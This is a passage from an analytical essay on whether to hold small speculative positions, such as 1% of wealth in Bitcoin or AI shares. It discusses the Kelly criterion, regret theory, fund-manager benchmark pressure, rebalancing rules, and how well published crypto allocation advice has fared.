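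A seller can often choose the size of the gain an asset promises. For example, a token's seller can raise the figure on its website from a hundredfold to a millionfold at no cost. A buyer who gives either gain a 0.01% chance will refuse the token at the first figure and think it a great bargain at the second. His probability should fall as the promised gain grows, because far fewer assets rise a millionfold than a hundredfold, and because a seller who believed the larger figure would be reluctant to sell.

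Risk aversion gives a second defence, which works even if the investor gets the probability wrong. Suppose he has $100,000 and logarithmic utility, and is offered a one in a million chance of owning all $221 trillion of the world's investable assets. The expected value is $221 million, but he should pay at most about $2 for it. Financial payoffs can't exceed the world's wealth, so nobody can promise him enough to justify handing over his wallet.

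Many investors instead set a limit on all their speculative stakes together, such as 5% of their wealth. If the investor with forty bad tickets divides 5% among them, her expected loss falls from 24% of her wealth to 3%, and she can never lose more than 5%. The limit also costs her little if one of the bets is another Bitcoin, since putting 0.02% of her wealth into an asset that rises 5,000-fold would double her wealth.

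However, if she refills the 5% every year and keeps buying such tickets, she loses about 26% of her wealth over ten years on average. The limit also doesn't help her choose among assets. If she ranks them by expected value, the whole 5% goes to whoever makes the wildest promise, and the limit only reduces how much she can lose. She can avoid that by spreading the money widely, but this takes time. With $100,000, she could put $20 (0.02%) into each of 250 assets, and at five hours each, the purchases would take about seven months of full-time work.

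So the limit needs a second rule for each asset, and the Kelly formula supplies one. An investor at least as risk-averse as the Kelly bettor should stake a smaller share of her wealth than the chance of success, however large the prize. If she can defend a chance of at most 0.1%, she should put in less than 0.1% of her wealth, which is less than $100 out of $100,000. To justify the familiar 1% position, she needs to believe the chance is above 1% and have some evidence for that besides the size of the prize.

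## Regret, careers and benchmarks

The 4% buyer may accept every calculation so far and still want a ticket. It loses money on average and doesn't protect him against any other loss, but he would hate to turn it down and then watch his neighbours collect 20 each. A professional fund manager has a more practical worry of this kind, since her clients may leave if she misses a rise. Neither reason depends on the asset's expected return, so either could in principle justify holding an asset that is expected to lose money.

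### Minimising the worst regret

In decision theory, *regret* is the gap between what one got and what the best choice in hindsight would have given. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. This rule, *minimax regret*, needs no probabilities, so it appeals to people who have no idea how likely an asset is to succeed.

To apply it to the ticket, the investor needs a cap on his stake, because otherwise he could always regret not having bought more. Call the cap *c* and the amount he spends *s*. If the ticket pays, the best choice was to spend the whole cap, and he regrets the gain on the part he didn't use, 19(*c* − *s*). If it fails, the best choice was to spend nothing, and he regrets *s*. A larger stake reduces the one regret and increases the other, so the worst case is mildest when they are equal:

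19(*c* − *s*) = *s*, which gives *s* = 0.95*c*.

With a cap of 1,000 he spends 950, and his regret is 950 whatever happens. Had he bought nothing, it could have reached 19,000.

The calculation did not use the chance of winning. The table compares the rule with choosing whichever of 0 and 1,000 is better on average.

| Chance that the ticket pays | Average result of spending 950 | Average result of the better choice |
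|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −931 | 0 |
| 1% | −760 | 0 |
| 4% | −190 | 0 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | +950 | +1,000 |

Ignoring the odds costs him very little if the ticket is a good bet, but nearly the whole stake if it is hopeless. For any bet that pays a fixed sum or nothing, the rule gives a stake of 1 minus the break-even probability, as a share of the cap. A token advertised as offering a 5,000-fold gain would get 99.98% of the cap, however much the investor doubted the claim.

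The cap therefore determines the size of his stake. If he raises it from 1,000 to 2,000, his stake rises from 950 to 1,900, even though the ticket is the same. The statistician Herman Chernoff made a general version of this objection in 1954, when he pointed out that under minimax regret, adding an option can reverse a person's ranking of the existing ones, even if the person doesn't choose the new one.

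Considering regret causes trouble here only when the probabilities are ignored. If the 4% buyer weights each regret by its probability and minimises the average, he buys nothing, just as he would if he maximised expected value. The two methods agree because his choice doesn't affect the best result in hindsight in each case.

### When missing out hurts more than it costs

In 1982 David Bell and, independently, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published theories of choice that account for regret while still weighing outcomes by their probabilities. In *regret theory*, people value a result partly for itself and partly by comparison with what another choice would have given them. The key assumption is that large regrets hurt disproportionately more than small ones.

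A simple version assumes that pain grows with the square of regret. Suppose the 4% buyer can buy any fraction of one ticket. If the ticket wins, owning half of it halves his regret and removes three quarters of the pain, while owning a tenth removes 19%. His average loss grows only in proportion to his stake, so the first small fraction reduces the pain most for the money he expects to lose. How much he should buy depends on how painful it would be to miss the whole gain.

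| Missing the gain of 19 would hurt as much as losing | Share of a ticket he should buy |
|---|---|
| 2.5 or less | none |
| 5 | 47% |
| 10 | 70% |
| 19 | 81% |

This is probably the best defence of a small holding for someone who expects to lose money on it, but it works only near the break-even point. If he put the chance at 1%, he should buy some only if missing the gain of 19 would hurt more than losing 40.

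Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel prize for his theory of how to balance risk and return in a portfolio, didn't use that theory for his own pension. He told the journalist Jason Zweig that he should have calculated how the different assets moved together. Instead he imagined his grief if shares rose sharply and he owned none, or fell sharply when all his money was in them. "My intention was to minimize my future regret," he said, and he split his contributions equally between shares and bonds.

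An equal split between shares and bonds minimizes the maximum regret of someone who thinks shares could beat bonds by as much as they could lag them. If he thought shares might do up to 40 percentage points better or 20 worse, he would minimize it by putting two thirds in shares.

Sébastien Michenaud and Bruno Solnik applied regret theory to currencies in 2008. An American who owns Japanese shares can pay to hedge them against changes in the yen. If she expects the yen neither to rise nor to fall, and it moves independently of her other assets, it only adds risk, and under ordinary theory she should hedge all of it. But she will then regret the hedge if the yen rises. In their model, an investor who dislikes regret hedges only part of the risk, and the share she hedges falls towards half as regret comes to matter more than risk. In a version with squared regret that gives the two equal weight,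 she hedges three quarters. Regret leads her to keep a position with no expected return, which is close to what the doubter does.

### Whether avoiding regret is a good reason

Bell, Loomes and Sugden did not think it was a mistake to allow for regret. Regret is a real feeling, and the 4% buyer who puts 1% of his wealth in the ticket pays about 0.2% of his wealth on average to avoid it. People spend more than that to insure things they could easily replace.

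However, the buyer may overestimate how much he would regret missing out. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues reported in 2004 that commuters who had just missed a train felt less regret than other people expected them to. If the buyer expects missing out to hurt as much as a loss of 5, but it would really hurt as much as a loss of 2, he should hold none.

Regret is also selective, because a buyer imagines missing the asset everybody is talking about and feels nothing about the thousands he has never heard of. If he buys whatever he would regret missing, he will buy what other people have promoted most. Under regret theory, a person can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because each comparison brings a different regret to mind. Loomes and Sugden defended such cycles as reasonable, but someone who pays a little for each swap can end up with the option he started with and less money.

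A better argument for buying a little is that it may prevent a worse mistake later. In his December 2025 memo, Marks described how bubbles draw in people who "feel incredible envy and regret" at having stayed out. Suppose the 4% buyer has wealth of 100 and stays out, and excitement pushes the ticket's price up to 2. If he then gives in and stakes 20, he loses 12 on average. A stake of 1 at today's price loses 0.2 on average, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that he gives in later by at least 1.7 percentage points, say from 10% to 8.3%. It might instead raise that chance, since people who own a little of something tend to follow its price, and he would have to know himself well to predict which would happen.

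### Marks's advice on AI shares

Marks ended the December memo with advice for people who can't tell whether AI is a bubble. He said nobody should go all-in without accepting the risk of ruin, or stay all-out and risk missing a great technological advance. "A moderate position, applied with selectivity and prudence, seems like the best approach," he wrote.

Two months later, Marks (2026) repeated the passage word for word in *AI Hurtles Ahead*. His recommendation was unchanged, although he thought more highly of the technology and now guessed that people were more likely to underestimate AI's potential than to overestimate it. He added that this did not make AI investments cheap, "or even fairly priced", but gave no view on the price itself.

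In his newest memo, *A Layman Thinks About AI* (11 November 2026), Marks writes that how much to invest, and in what form, "are decisions we each must make", but that an unclear future is no reason to decline altogether. A Chinese summary, NetEase's *Howard Marks: A Layman's Thoughts on AI* (2026), reports that he wants investors to respond to uncertainty by restraining the size of their positions and the risks they take, but still to act.

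The warning against going all-in follows from the Kelly formula, whatever one thinks of AI, but the warning against staying out is harder to support. Arrow's result would justify some holding if AI shares had a positive expected excess return, but Marks declines to say that they do, and uncertainty alone doesn't create one. In the November memo he calculates that an investor with a 60% chance of being right about each of four things has only a 13% chance of being right about all four. He then lists six things an AI investor must get at least somewhat right, including the demand for computing power and who will benefit. At 60% each, and if they are independent, the chance of getting all six right is 4.7%, which is slightly too low to justify buying the ticket.

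Missing a technological advance is also different from missing a profit. According to the December memo, aviation shares fell 96% between May 1929 and May 1932, and radio lost 97% of its value in the same crash. Someone who put a moderate 10% of her wealth in aviation at the peak lost nearly all of that 10%, while someone who stayed out could still fly. Warren Buffett once pointed out that three of some 2,000 American car companies survived.

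The remaining arguments are regret and the market weight, which is a sensible starting point for anyone without an opinion. The market weight supports Marks's conclusion well, but it also makes "moderate" a much bigger number than most readers probably imagine. Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft alone make up about 21% of the S&P 500, according to Dong in *If Everyone Is Talking About a Bubble, It May Not Have Burst Yet*. David Booth, co-founder of the fund company Dimensional, argued in Fortune (2026) that someone who owns a broad portfolio already owns AI shares and needn't pick winners. Such an investor can follow Marks's advice without changing the portfolio.

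The phrase about missing out sounds more like regret, which Marks elsewhere blames for bubbles. He also has a financial interest in the answer. He disclosed in December that his firm, Oaktree, had invested in data centres and that its parent company was raising $10 billion for AI infrastructure. But his three memos contain far more warnings than encouragement, so I wouldn't put much weight on that interest.

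Marks used a stronger argument of this type after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. Long reports Marks's account, from a July 2026 podcast, in *AI Has Changed My Judgement, but Nobody Can Predict the Future*. Marks reasoned that if the financial system collapsed, it would make no difference whether Oaktree had invested, but if the system survived and Oaktree hadn't invested, it would have failed its clients. Oaktree invested about $7 billion in one quarter.

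That reasoning holds without an estimate of the odds if its premise is true, because buying costs nothing if money becomes worthless and pays off if it doesn't. It leaves out the case in which the system survives but prices fall much further first. The premise fails for AI shares, because the rest of the world would carry on after a crash and the lost money would still have value.

### Why a fund manager can't easily hold none

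Oaktree's fear of failing its clients is familiar to anyone who manages other people's money. Clients compare the results of most share funds with a benchmark, an index such as the S&P 500, so owning none of a share in the index is a bet against that share. Suppose a share makes up 7% of the index, roughly the average for Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft. A manager who owns none of it trails the index by 7 percentage points if the share doubles and nothing else moves, and beats it by 3.5 if the share halves. She avoids this risk only by keeping 7% of the fund in the share.

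Merton's formula can be adapted to this by measuring everything from the benchmark:

holding = index weight + expected return relative to the rest of the index ÷ (aversion to lagging × variance of that relative return).

Suppose a manager expects the share to return 4 points a year less than the rest, with a standard deviation of 30% for the difference. A private investor with a γ of 4 and the same opinion would cut the 7% by about 11 points, so he would own none. If the manager dislikes departing from the index five times as much, she cuts only 2.2 points and keeps 4.8% of her clients' money in the share.

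The same fear of trailing the benchmark discourages managers from holding assets outside the index. Bitcoin isn't in the S&P 500, so a manager who is measured against that index and doubts bitcoin can own none without taking any risk relative to her benchmark. Her clients' holdings depend on what the index includes as well as on what she believes.

Andrea Buffa, Dimitri Vayanos and Paul Woolley showed in 2022 how this can push prices further from what assets are worth. In their model, clients can't be sure which managers have skill, so they limit how far a manager may stray from the index. Suppose the limit is 4 points, and the sceptical manager holds 3% of the share with the 7% weight. If the share doubles while the rest of the index stays flat, its weight rises to 13.1% and her holding to 5.8%. She is now 7.3 points below the index and has to buy until she holds 9.1%, even though she thinks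 the share is more overpriced than before. Managers who hold more than the index weight of an underpriced share face less of this pressure, since its weight shrinks as it falls. Buffa and colleagues conclude that the limits tend to raise prices overall and make overvalued shares more volatile.

### The technology bubble of 2000

Technology shares rose sharply in the late 1990s, and the Nasdaq index lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Several well-known investors had expected the fall and lost their jobs anyway.

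Julian Robertson refused to buy technology shares for his hedge fund firm, Tiger Management. Losses and withdrawals reduced its assets from over $20 billion in 1998 to about $6 billion, and in March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked, he announced that he was closing it. In London, Tony Dye of Phillips & Drew kept pension money out of expensive shares for years while clients left. He left the firm at around the same time as Robertson's announcement. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's Quantum Fund, gave up his doubts in 1999 and bought technology shares. He made a large profit that year, then lost about a fifth of the fund early in 2000 and resigned.

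In a 2004 study of the holdings that hedge funds reported to regulators, Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel found that the funds as a group had held more of their money in technology shares than the market did. They had not bet against the bubble. The funds' exposure peaked around September 1999, about six months before prices, and they avoided much of the crash by selling many shares before prices fell. Brunnermeier and Nagel concluded that the funds probably knew about the bubble and rode it.

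A fund manager can therefore have a good reason to own a share she is certain will crash, if she doesn't know when. Suppose she has a 20% chance of losing her job in each year that she trails the index. After three such years, she has only about an even chance of still having it. Owning the share helps protect her job, but her clients bear the loss when it crashes. They may still benefit if a moderate holding stops them from leaving for a more fashionable fund at the top, which is the same bargain the 4% buyer tries to make with himself.

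Private investors have no clients to lose, so when a professional says they must own some of an asset, they should ask whether she is thinking of her savings or her job. Jim Paulsen, a veteran strategist whom Dong quotes, said that investors can't give up technology shares even if they are worried, because the shares keep beating everything else. His remark accurately describes the pressure on fund managers, but it gives private investors no information about future returns.

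### What fund managers believe and what they own

Bank of America surveys fund managers every month and reports their position in a sector as the *net overweight*, the percentage of managers who hold more than the benchmark weight minus the percentage who hold less. In early October 2026 it surveyed 161 managers, who together managed $453 billion. The net overweight in technology was 37%, the highest since August 2020, yet about 45% of the managers expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42% did not, according to JRJ's *Bank of America Survey Sounds a Crowding Alarm* (2026).

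Managers with more than the benchmark weight outnumbered those with less by 37 percentage points, so at most 31.5% were underweight. If the same people answered both questions, at least 13.5% of managers expected a bubble and weren't underweight, which is three in ten of those who expected one. The true figure is probably higher. These managers weren't necessarily acting against their beliefs. A bubble that forms in 2027 would first push prices up, so a manager who expects one and thinks she can sell in time has a reason to own technology shares now, as the hedge funds did in 1999.

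By November, the share of managers who named an AI bubble as the greatest risk to the world economy had risen from 23% to 34%, Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) reports. This question differs from October's, because a manager can call a bubble the greatest risk while thinking it unlikely. The net overweight in technology fell from 37% to 12%, the biggest monthly cut since June 2006, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). And 52% of managers expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a cut in its AI spending within six months.

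So these professionals do respond to their doubts, and far more quickly than the Vanguard clients whom Giglio and colleagues studied. But even after the largest cut in twenty years, more of them were overweight in technology than underweight, relative to the benchmark. Fear of lagging the index can explain why a doubtful manager stays close to 7% in a share with a 7% weight, but not why she would hold 10%, since she would then lag the index if the share fell. The managers who were overweight presumably still expected technology to do better than the rest of the market, or expected to sell before others did.

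## Keeping a small position small

If an investor puts 1% of her wealth into an asset she doubts and the price rises, the holding becomes a larger share of her wealth without any decision on her part. If the price falls, she may be tempted to buy more. She could keep the position small by *rebalancing*, which means buying or selling to bring a holding back to its planned share. She could also cap the money she puts in or the risk she takes, or write down in advance when she will sell. These rules have quite different effects, and strict rebalancing gives up nearly all of the gain that made the small stake attractive.

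### A 1% stake that rises 250-fold

Casares argued that putting 1% of a portfolio in Bitcoin could more than double the portfolio's value. Suppose a portfolio of 100 starts with 1 in Bitcoin and 99 in other assets, whose prices stay flat. If Bitcoin rises to 250 times its starting price and the investor never sells, she ends with 99 + 250, or 349, and Bitcoin makes up 72% of the portfolio.

Now suppose she rebalances continually, so that Bitcoin is always 1% of the portfolio. A small rise in Bitcoin then adds only a hundredth of that rise to her wealth, and the gains compound to

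final wealth ÷ starting wealth = (final price ÷ starting price)ᶠ,

where *f* is the share she keeps in Bitcoin. For a 250-fold rise and a share of 1%, this is 250 to the power of 0.01, or 1.057, a gain of about 6%. Price swings on the way help her slightly, because she keeps selling after rises and buying after falls. At a volatility of 60% this adds about 0.18% a year, or a little under 2% over ten years.

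The table shows some rules between these two. The last column assumes that Bitcoin then falls to zero before she can trade again.

| Rule | Portfolio after the 250-fold rise | Bitcoin's share of it | Portfolio if Bitcoin then becomes worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never sell | 349 | 72% | 99 |
| Sell half once the price has doubled, then leave the rest | 225 | 56% | 100 |
| Sell whatever exceeds 20% of the portfolio | 197 | 20% | 157 |
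| Sell whatever exceeds 10% | 150 | 10% | 135 |
| Sell whatever exceeds 5% | 126 | 5% | 120 |
| Go back to 1% after each tenfold rise | 121 | 2.5% | 118 |
| Stay at 1% throughout | 106 | 1% | 105 |

The portfolio more than doubles only under the first two rules, and both leave most of the investor's wealth in an asset she once thought would probably fail.

Casares wrote that it is hard to double a portfolio from a 1% stake if the owner rebalances after every tenfold rise. He told readers to invest the money at once and "forget about it for 7 to 10 years". After six years of giving this advice, he thought people found forgetting the hardest part. For those who couldn't resist trading, he suggested splitting the money into one pot to leave alone and another to trade. If the owner split a 1% stake evenly and lost everything in the trading pot, a 250-fold rise would still take a portfolio of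 100 to about 224.

Bitcoin cost about $4,000 when he wrote, in March 2019. It peaked at about $126,000 in October 2025, when the investor who never sold had 130.5, with 24% of it in Bitcoin. On 4 December 2026 it traded at $49,581, according to The Korea Times' *Bitcoin falls below $50,000 for first time since 2024* (2026). At $50,000 she had 111.5, with 11% in Bitcoin. *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow* (Cabral, 2026) reported that the price fell below $42,000 a day later. At $42,000 her portfolio was worth 16% less than at the peak fourteen months earlier, because of a position she may still have thought of as 1%.

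An investor who started with the same 1% but sold whatever exceeded 5% would have had only 114 at the peak. At $50,000 he has 110.6, almost as much as she does, and below about $45,500 he is ahead. An investor who kept the position at 1% throughout would have gained about 4%, including what the price swings added. These figures ignore tax, which would reduce the sellers' gains.

Casares's ten-year period ends in March 2029. Bitcoin would have to rise at least twentyfold in a little over two years to reach $1 million by then.

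### Whether a rise is a reason to sell

Merton's formula favours rebalancing if a rise in price leaves an asset's expected excess return and variance unchanged. The best share of wealth is then unchanged too, so the investor should sell the excess. That assumption is reasonable for a broad fund of shares but a poor fit for a bet on a single uncertain event.

The buyer who gives the ticket a 10% chance when its price is 1 has a Kelly stake of 5.3% of her wealth. Some news comes out, and the price doubles to 2, which raises the break-even probability to 10%. If she started with 100, her holding is now worth 10.5 out of total wealth of 105.3, or 10%.

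Whether she should sell depends on how convincing she finds the news. If she thinks it is irrelevant, her estimate is still 10%, which now matches the market's, so she should sell the whole position. If she finds the news exactly as convincing as the market does, she should raise her odds by the same factor. The market's odds rose from 1 to 19 to 1 to 9, a factor of 2.1. Hers therefore rise from 1 to 9 to about 2.1 to 9, a probability of 19%. Her Kelly stake is then (0.19 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 10%, which she already holds, so she should do nothing.

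This holds for any level of risk aversion. When she bought, she chose how much money she would have if the ticket pays and how much if it fails. The news changed neither amount, and it moved her odds and the market's together, so the position she chose still suits her.

Never selling can thus be sensible for an investor who takes each rise in Bitcoin's price as evidence that it has become more likely to succeed. An investor who holds a little "in case" rarely trusts the price that much. If the news raises her estimate of the chance of success from 10% to 14%, her Kelly stake at the new price is 4.4%, and she should sell more than half of her tickets. A fixed cap is a crude substitute for this judgement, but it is useful to people who doubt they could tell real news from excitement while their holding was soaring.

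Even a believer should sell most of the position once the bet has paid off. If Bitcoin reached $1 million, as in Casares's success scenario, it would no longer offer a 250-fold gain. If its volatility had fallen to 40% and its expected excess return were 6% a year, like that of shares, an investor with a γ of 4 should hold about 9% of her wealth in it, far less than the 72% the position would have grown to.

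### Capping the loss

The simplest limit is a cap on the total money an investor will ever put in. If the investor doesn't borrow, the cap is also the most they can lose. It has to include later purchases because, as Casares observed, when the price drops a lot, people buy more to lower their average cost and end up with more invested than they can afford to lose.

Ordinary rebalancing breaks this cap too, because the investor buys after every fall. If Bitcoin loses 99% of its value and she continually tops it back up to 1% of her wealth, she loses about 4.5% of her wealth instead of 1%. With a 5% target she loses 21%. Rebalancing less often reduces the extra loss but doesn't eliminate it. An investor who thinks the asset will probably fail would do better to sell when the position exceeds the cap and never top it up. She gives up the small gain that rebalancing can earn from price swings,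 but she shouldn't count on that gain from an asset that may never recover.

### Capping the share of risk

A 2% holding of a volatile asset can account for much more than 2% of a portfolio's ups and downs. The usual measure is

share of risk = share of wealth × (covariance with the whole portfolio ÷ variance of the whole portfolio).

The result of adding a coin with a volatility of 60% to a portfolio with a volatility of 12% depends heavily on how closely the two move together.

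| Share of wealth in the coin | Share of risk at a correlation of 0 | At 0.4 | At 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| 5% | 6.5% | 13.6% | 18.8% |
| 10% | 23.6% | 30.3% | 34.3% |

BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, applied this kind of reasoning in December 2024 when it recommended holding at most 2% in Bitcoin. McGrath (2024), in *BlackRock recommends investing no more than 2% of your portfolio in Bitcoin*, reports the company's argument that a larger holding would "sharply increase" Bitcoin's share of the portfolio's total risk. She writes that 2% carries about as much risk as the "Magnificent Seven" large technology companies do in a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds. The comparison can only hold for a typical one of the seven companies. A 3% holding in a share with 30% volatility and a correlation of 0.7 with the portfolio contributes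 about 5% of the risk, and all seven together contribute several times that.

Unlike a fixed percentage, a risk cap adjusts the position as the asset's volatility and its correlation with the rest of the portfolio change. If that correlation rises from 0.4 to 0.8, an investor who wants to keep Bitcoin to about 5% of her risk has to cut her stake from 2% to a bit over 1%. Volatility and correlation tend to jump during a crash, so she often has to sell just after the price has fallen. The cap also doesn't depend on the return she expects. BlackRock's advice applied only "provided you believe it will become more widely adopted in the future", which a doubter doesn't believe.

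### Capping all speculative stakes together

A 5% limit on all long shots together caps the total loss, but five stakes of 1% spread the risk only if they don't fail together. On the night of 4 December 2026, Bitcoin was down almost 14% in 24 hours, and Ether, XRP and Solana also had double-digit losses, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Slips Below $50,000 as Crypto Selling Extends Decline* (2026). Five equally volatile but uncorrelated assets, each with a volatility of 60%, would form a basket with a volatility of 27%. If five coins with that volatility have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, the basket's volatility is still 55%, so they are nearly one position for the purpose of a limit.

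Randy Cohen, Christopher Polk and Bernhard Silli found some evidence on whether extra small positions improve returns. They studied the shares that American fund managers hold and picked out each manager's "best idea", roughly the share the manager held furthest above its market weight after allowing for risk. These best ideas beat the market and the managers' other holdings by about 2.8 to 4.5 percentage points a year, depending on the comparison. The other holdings did not do significantly better than the market.

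Cohen, Polk and Silli concluded that investors would gain if managers held shares in fewer companies. This is only limited evidence against a small stake in an asset one doubts, because managers fill out their portfolios for many reasons, such as staying close to a benchmark, and they expect few of those shares to collapse. These holdings also didn't underperform the market. But the study suggests that people who hold many small positions they feel lukewarm about shouldn't expect those positions to reflect skill.

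### Writing down when to sell

Many investors use a stop-loss, a plan to sell if the price falls by a set amount. This rule can defeat the purpose of holding a long shot. Casares lists six rallies in Bitcoin's first ten years and the crash that followed each.

| Peak | Low after it | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| $0.39 (2010) | $0.19 | 51% |
| just over $1 (February 2011) | $0.68 | about a third |
| $29 (2011) | $2 | 93% |
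| $230 (April 2013) | $66 | 71% |
| $1,147 (December 2013) | $177 | 85% |
| $19,783 (December 2017) | under $3,200 | at least 84% |

A rule to sell once the price had halved from its peak would have led to a sale in five of the six. Someone who bought at 5 cents in July 2010 would have sold at about 20 cents a few months later and missed the rest of the rise to $4,000.

An exit rule works better when it is tied to the reason for holding. Besides a selling price, the 10% buyer could write down that she will sell if the seller misses a payment to other winners, and that she will review the holding on a fixed date. For people who bought because of Casares's forecast, that date could be March 2029. If Bitcoin is nowhere near $1 million then, the forecast has failed and they need a new reason to keep holding.

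Cuban sold most of his Bitcoin partly because it had not worked as a hedge. He was responding to evidence, though he doesn't seem to have decided beforehand what evidence would make him sell.

### Whether people keep to limits

The best evidence comes from *Are Cryptos Different?* (Kogan, Makarov and colleagues, 2023), which compares how the same people treat different assets. It uses the trades of 200,000 customers of eToro, an online broker, from 2015 to 2019. About 64% of them had traded both shares and crypto. For each day, the researchers split the change in an asset's share of the customers' portfolios into the part due to its price and the part due to buying and selling.

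The customers sold shares after price rises and bought them after falls, so much that a share's weight in their portfolios tended to go down on days when its price went up. They did the same with gold. With crypto they did almost nothing, even on the days with the largest moves, so its weight followed the price.

Kogan and colleagues found that inattention doesn't explain the pattern, which held among people who had traded something in the previous week and among active customers with at least 30% of their money in shares and 30% in crypto. The pattern also didn't change after the crash of early 2018. High fees don't explain it either, since gold was also expensive to trade, and when eToro abolished fees on shares in 18 countries in 2019, customers there didn't start rebalancing their shares more. Nor do lottery-like returns, since customers kept trading against the price in shares that had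 them.

The researchers guess that people read a rise in crypto as a sign that more people will adopt it, which would justify a higher price. When a higher price is justified, the ticket buyer should do nothing. But these customers probably weren't taking a long view, since their median holding period for crypto was 12 days. The sample is also unusual, since the average account held a little under $1,000 and every customer had at some point used eToro's feature for copying another trader. The results are better evidence of what small, active traders do from day to day than of what someone with a 1% stake in a retirement account would do.

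*Do You Even Crypto, Bro?* (Weber, Candia and colleagues, 2026) uses surveys of 15,000 to 25,000 members of a panel of American households, conducted every quarter since 2018. In the third quarter of 2021, 40% of crypto owners had less than 5% of their financial wealth in crypto, and 70% had less than 15%. About 20% had more than half. The average share was 19%, far above the common recommendations.

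Some of these large holdings probably began as small ones, because Bitcoin had risen about fourfold in the previous year. Many owners were also young, and half of a young person's savings may not be much money. The survey didn't count the value of homes or ask whether people had ever set themselves a limit. Still, 41% of owners wanted to hold more, 30% wanted to keep what they had and only 4% planned to sell. Most were not doubters, and those who gave a forecast expected crypto to return 22% on average over the next year, against 7% among people who owned none.

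In a 2025 experiment within the survey, Weber and colleagues told one randomly chosen group that Bitcoin had returned 14.3% over the past twelve months. That group then wanted to hold about 2 percentage points more of its wealth in crypto than the control group, which wanted 4.3% on average. Telling another group that American shares had returned 9.7% made little difference to what its members wanted to own. Someone who plans to trim a holding after a rise should expect to want more of it when the time comes.

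### Where the 1% to 5% rules come from

Published recommendations for crypto mostly fall between 1% and 5% of a portfolio. An early academic recommendation accompanied *Risks and Returns of Cryptocurrency* (Liu and Tsyvinski, 2018), which found that crypto returns had no exposure to most of the factors that move shares, currencies or commodities. Tsyvinski said at the time that an investor who expected Bitcoin to do as well as it had in the past should hold about 6%, one who expected it to do half as well should hold about 4%, and one who expected it to do much worse should still hold 1%.

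The pessimists for whom 1% was suggested could still expect an excellent return. Bitcoin had gone from under a dollar in early 2011 to several thousand, and they expected it only to do much worse than that. Arrow's condition justifies a stake for them, but not for someone who expects a loss. Liu and Tsyvinski also reported no link between Bitcoin and shares, but one has since appeared.

*The Cryptocurrency Participation Puzzle* (Duchin, Solomon and colleagues, 2022) calculates how pessimistic an investor must have been never to buy Bitcoin. It assumes the investor gave their starting opinion as much weight as ten years of data and updated it as actual returns came in. To stay out throughout, that investor had to begin by expecting a loss of 10.6% a month. For most less pessimistic starting opinions, the best holding was between 1% and 5% of the portfolio. Quantpedia's *What Is an Optimal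 Allocation to Cryptocurrencies?* gives two cases from the paper. An investor who began by expecting a loss of 2% a month should have held 3.0% on average, and one who began by expecting a loss of 5% a month should have held 0.9%.

The calculation shows how much a decade of gains should change an open-minded person's view. But it assumes that each month's return is an independent draw from the same distribution. A sceptic who thinks Bitcoin will one day collapse can accept every past return without changing his mind, because the price can rise for years before a collapse. Duchin and colleagues add that most people gloomy enough never to buy should have bet on a fall. That is true in theory, but a sceptic who can't or won't make such a bet is left with no position.

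Companies that sell crypto services usually rely on backtests, which calculate how a portfolio would have done in the past. The best known is Neureuter (2021), *Bitcoin's Role in Modern Investment Portfolios*, a report for Fidelity's crypto business subtitled "Getting Off Zero". Neureuter moved 1% of a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds into Bitcoin, rebalancing once a year from January 2015 to June 2021. The return rose from 9.9% to 12.5% a year, while the largest fall from a peak barely changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%. With 5% in Bitcoin, the return was 21.5%.

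Judging by Neureuter's own figures, the choice of rebalancing rule is more than the secondary concern he called it. With quarterly instead of yearly rebalancing, the 1% stake raised the return to only 11.5% a year, and about two fifths of the benefit disappeared. The 5% portfolio returned 17.1% instead of 21.5%. The likely reason is that Bitcoin's price rose more than fourteenfold during 2017, and yearly rebalancing let the holding grow untrimmed all year. With yearly rebalancing, roughly 70% of what the 1% stake added over six and a half years came in 2017.

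A more serious problem with the backtest is that nobody would have run it on an asset that had failed. Suppose 1,000 people each stake 1% of their wealth on a different ticket with a 4% chance of paying. About forty tickets pay. An analyst who later tests a 1% stake in one of those forty will find that it raised the portfolio by 19% and could have lost at most 1%. The average buyer lost 0.2% of their wealth. The test would give the same result whether the tickets were good bets or bad ones, because it includes only a ticket that paid.

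A fairer test starts on the day the advice appeared. The table uses the largest share each adviser recommended and assumes that other assets stayed flat and that an investor bought at the price of the time and held until 4 December 2026, when Bitcoin cost about $50,000. It adds two large banks to the advice already described. In October 2025 Morgan Stanley suggested up to 4% in crypto for clients seeking aggressive growth, 2% for more balanced ones and none for those who wanted to preserve their capital. In December 2025 Bank of America suggested 1% to 4% for clients comfortable with the risk.

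| Adviser | Bitcoin's price at the time | Largest share recommended | Effect on the whole portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Tsyvinski, August 2018 | about $7,000 | 6% | +37% |
| Casares, March 2019 | about $4,000 | 1% | +11.5% |
| Neureuter, September 2021 | about $40,000 to $53,000 | 5% (the largest in his rebalancing test) | between −0.3% and +1.3% |
| BlackRock, December 2024 | about $100,000 | 2% | −1.0% |
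| Morgan Stanley, October 2025 | about $123,000 | 4% | −2.4% |
| Bank of America, December 2025 | about $91,000 | 4% | −1.8% |

Six recommendations about one asset don't show who was right, and the results would have looked much better in October 2025. The table does show that the limits kept losses small, since a client who followed Morgan Stanley near the top lost 2.4% of the portfolio. It also shows that the big institutions arrived after most of the rise. Some advisers raised their recommended share as the price went up. In June 2025 the financial adviser Ric Edelman recommended 10% to 40% in crypto, having suggested a low single-digit share a few years earlier. A 40% stake bought that month, at around $107,000, had reduced the portfolio by about a fifth by 4 December 2026.

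Nearly all of these advisers had a business interest in Bitcoin. Fidelity stores and trades it for institutions, BlackRock had launched its own Bitcoin fund eleven months before it recommended 2%, and Bank of America published its range as it began letting its advisers recommend such funds. Even a low percentage adds up to a lot of business. If every investor in the world put 2% into Bitcoin, they would hold about $4.4 trillion of it, nearly five times the value of all existing Bitcoin at early-December prices.

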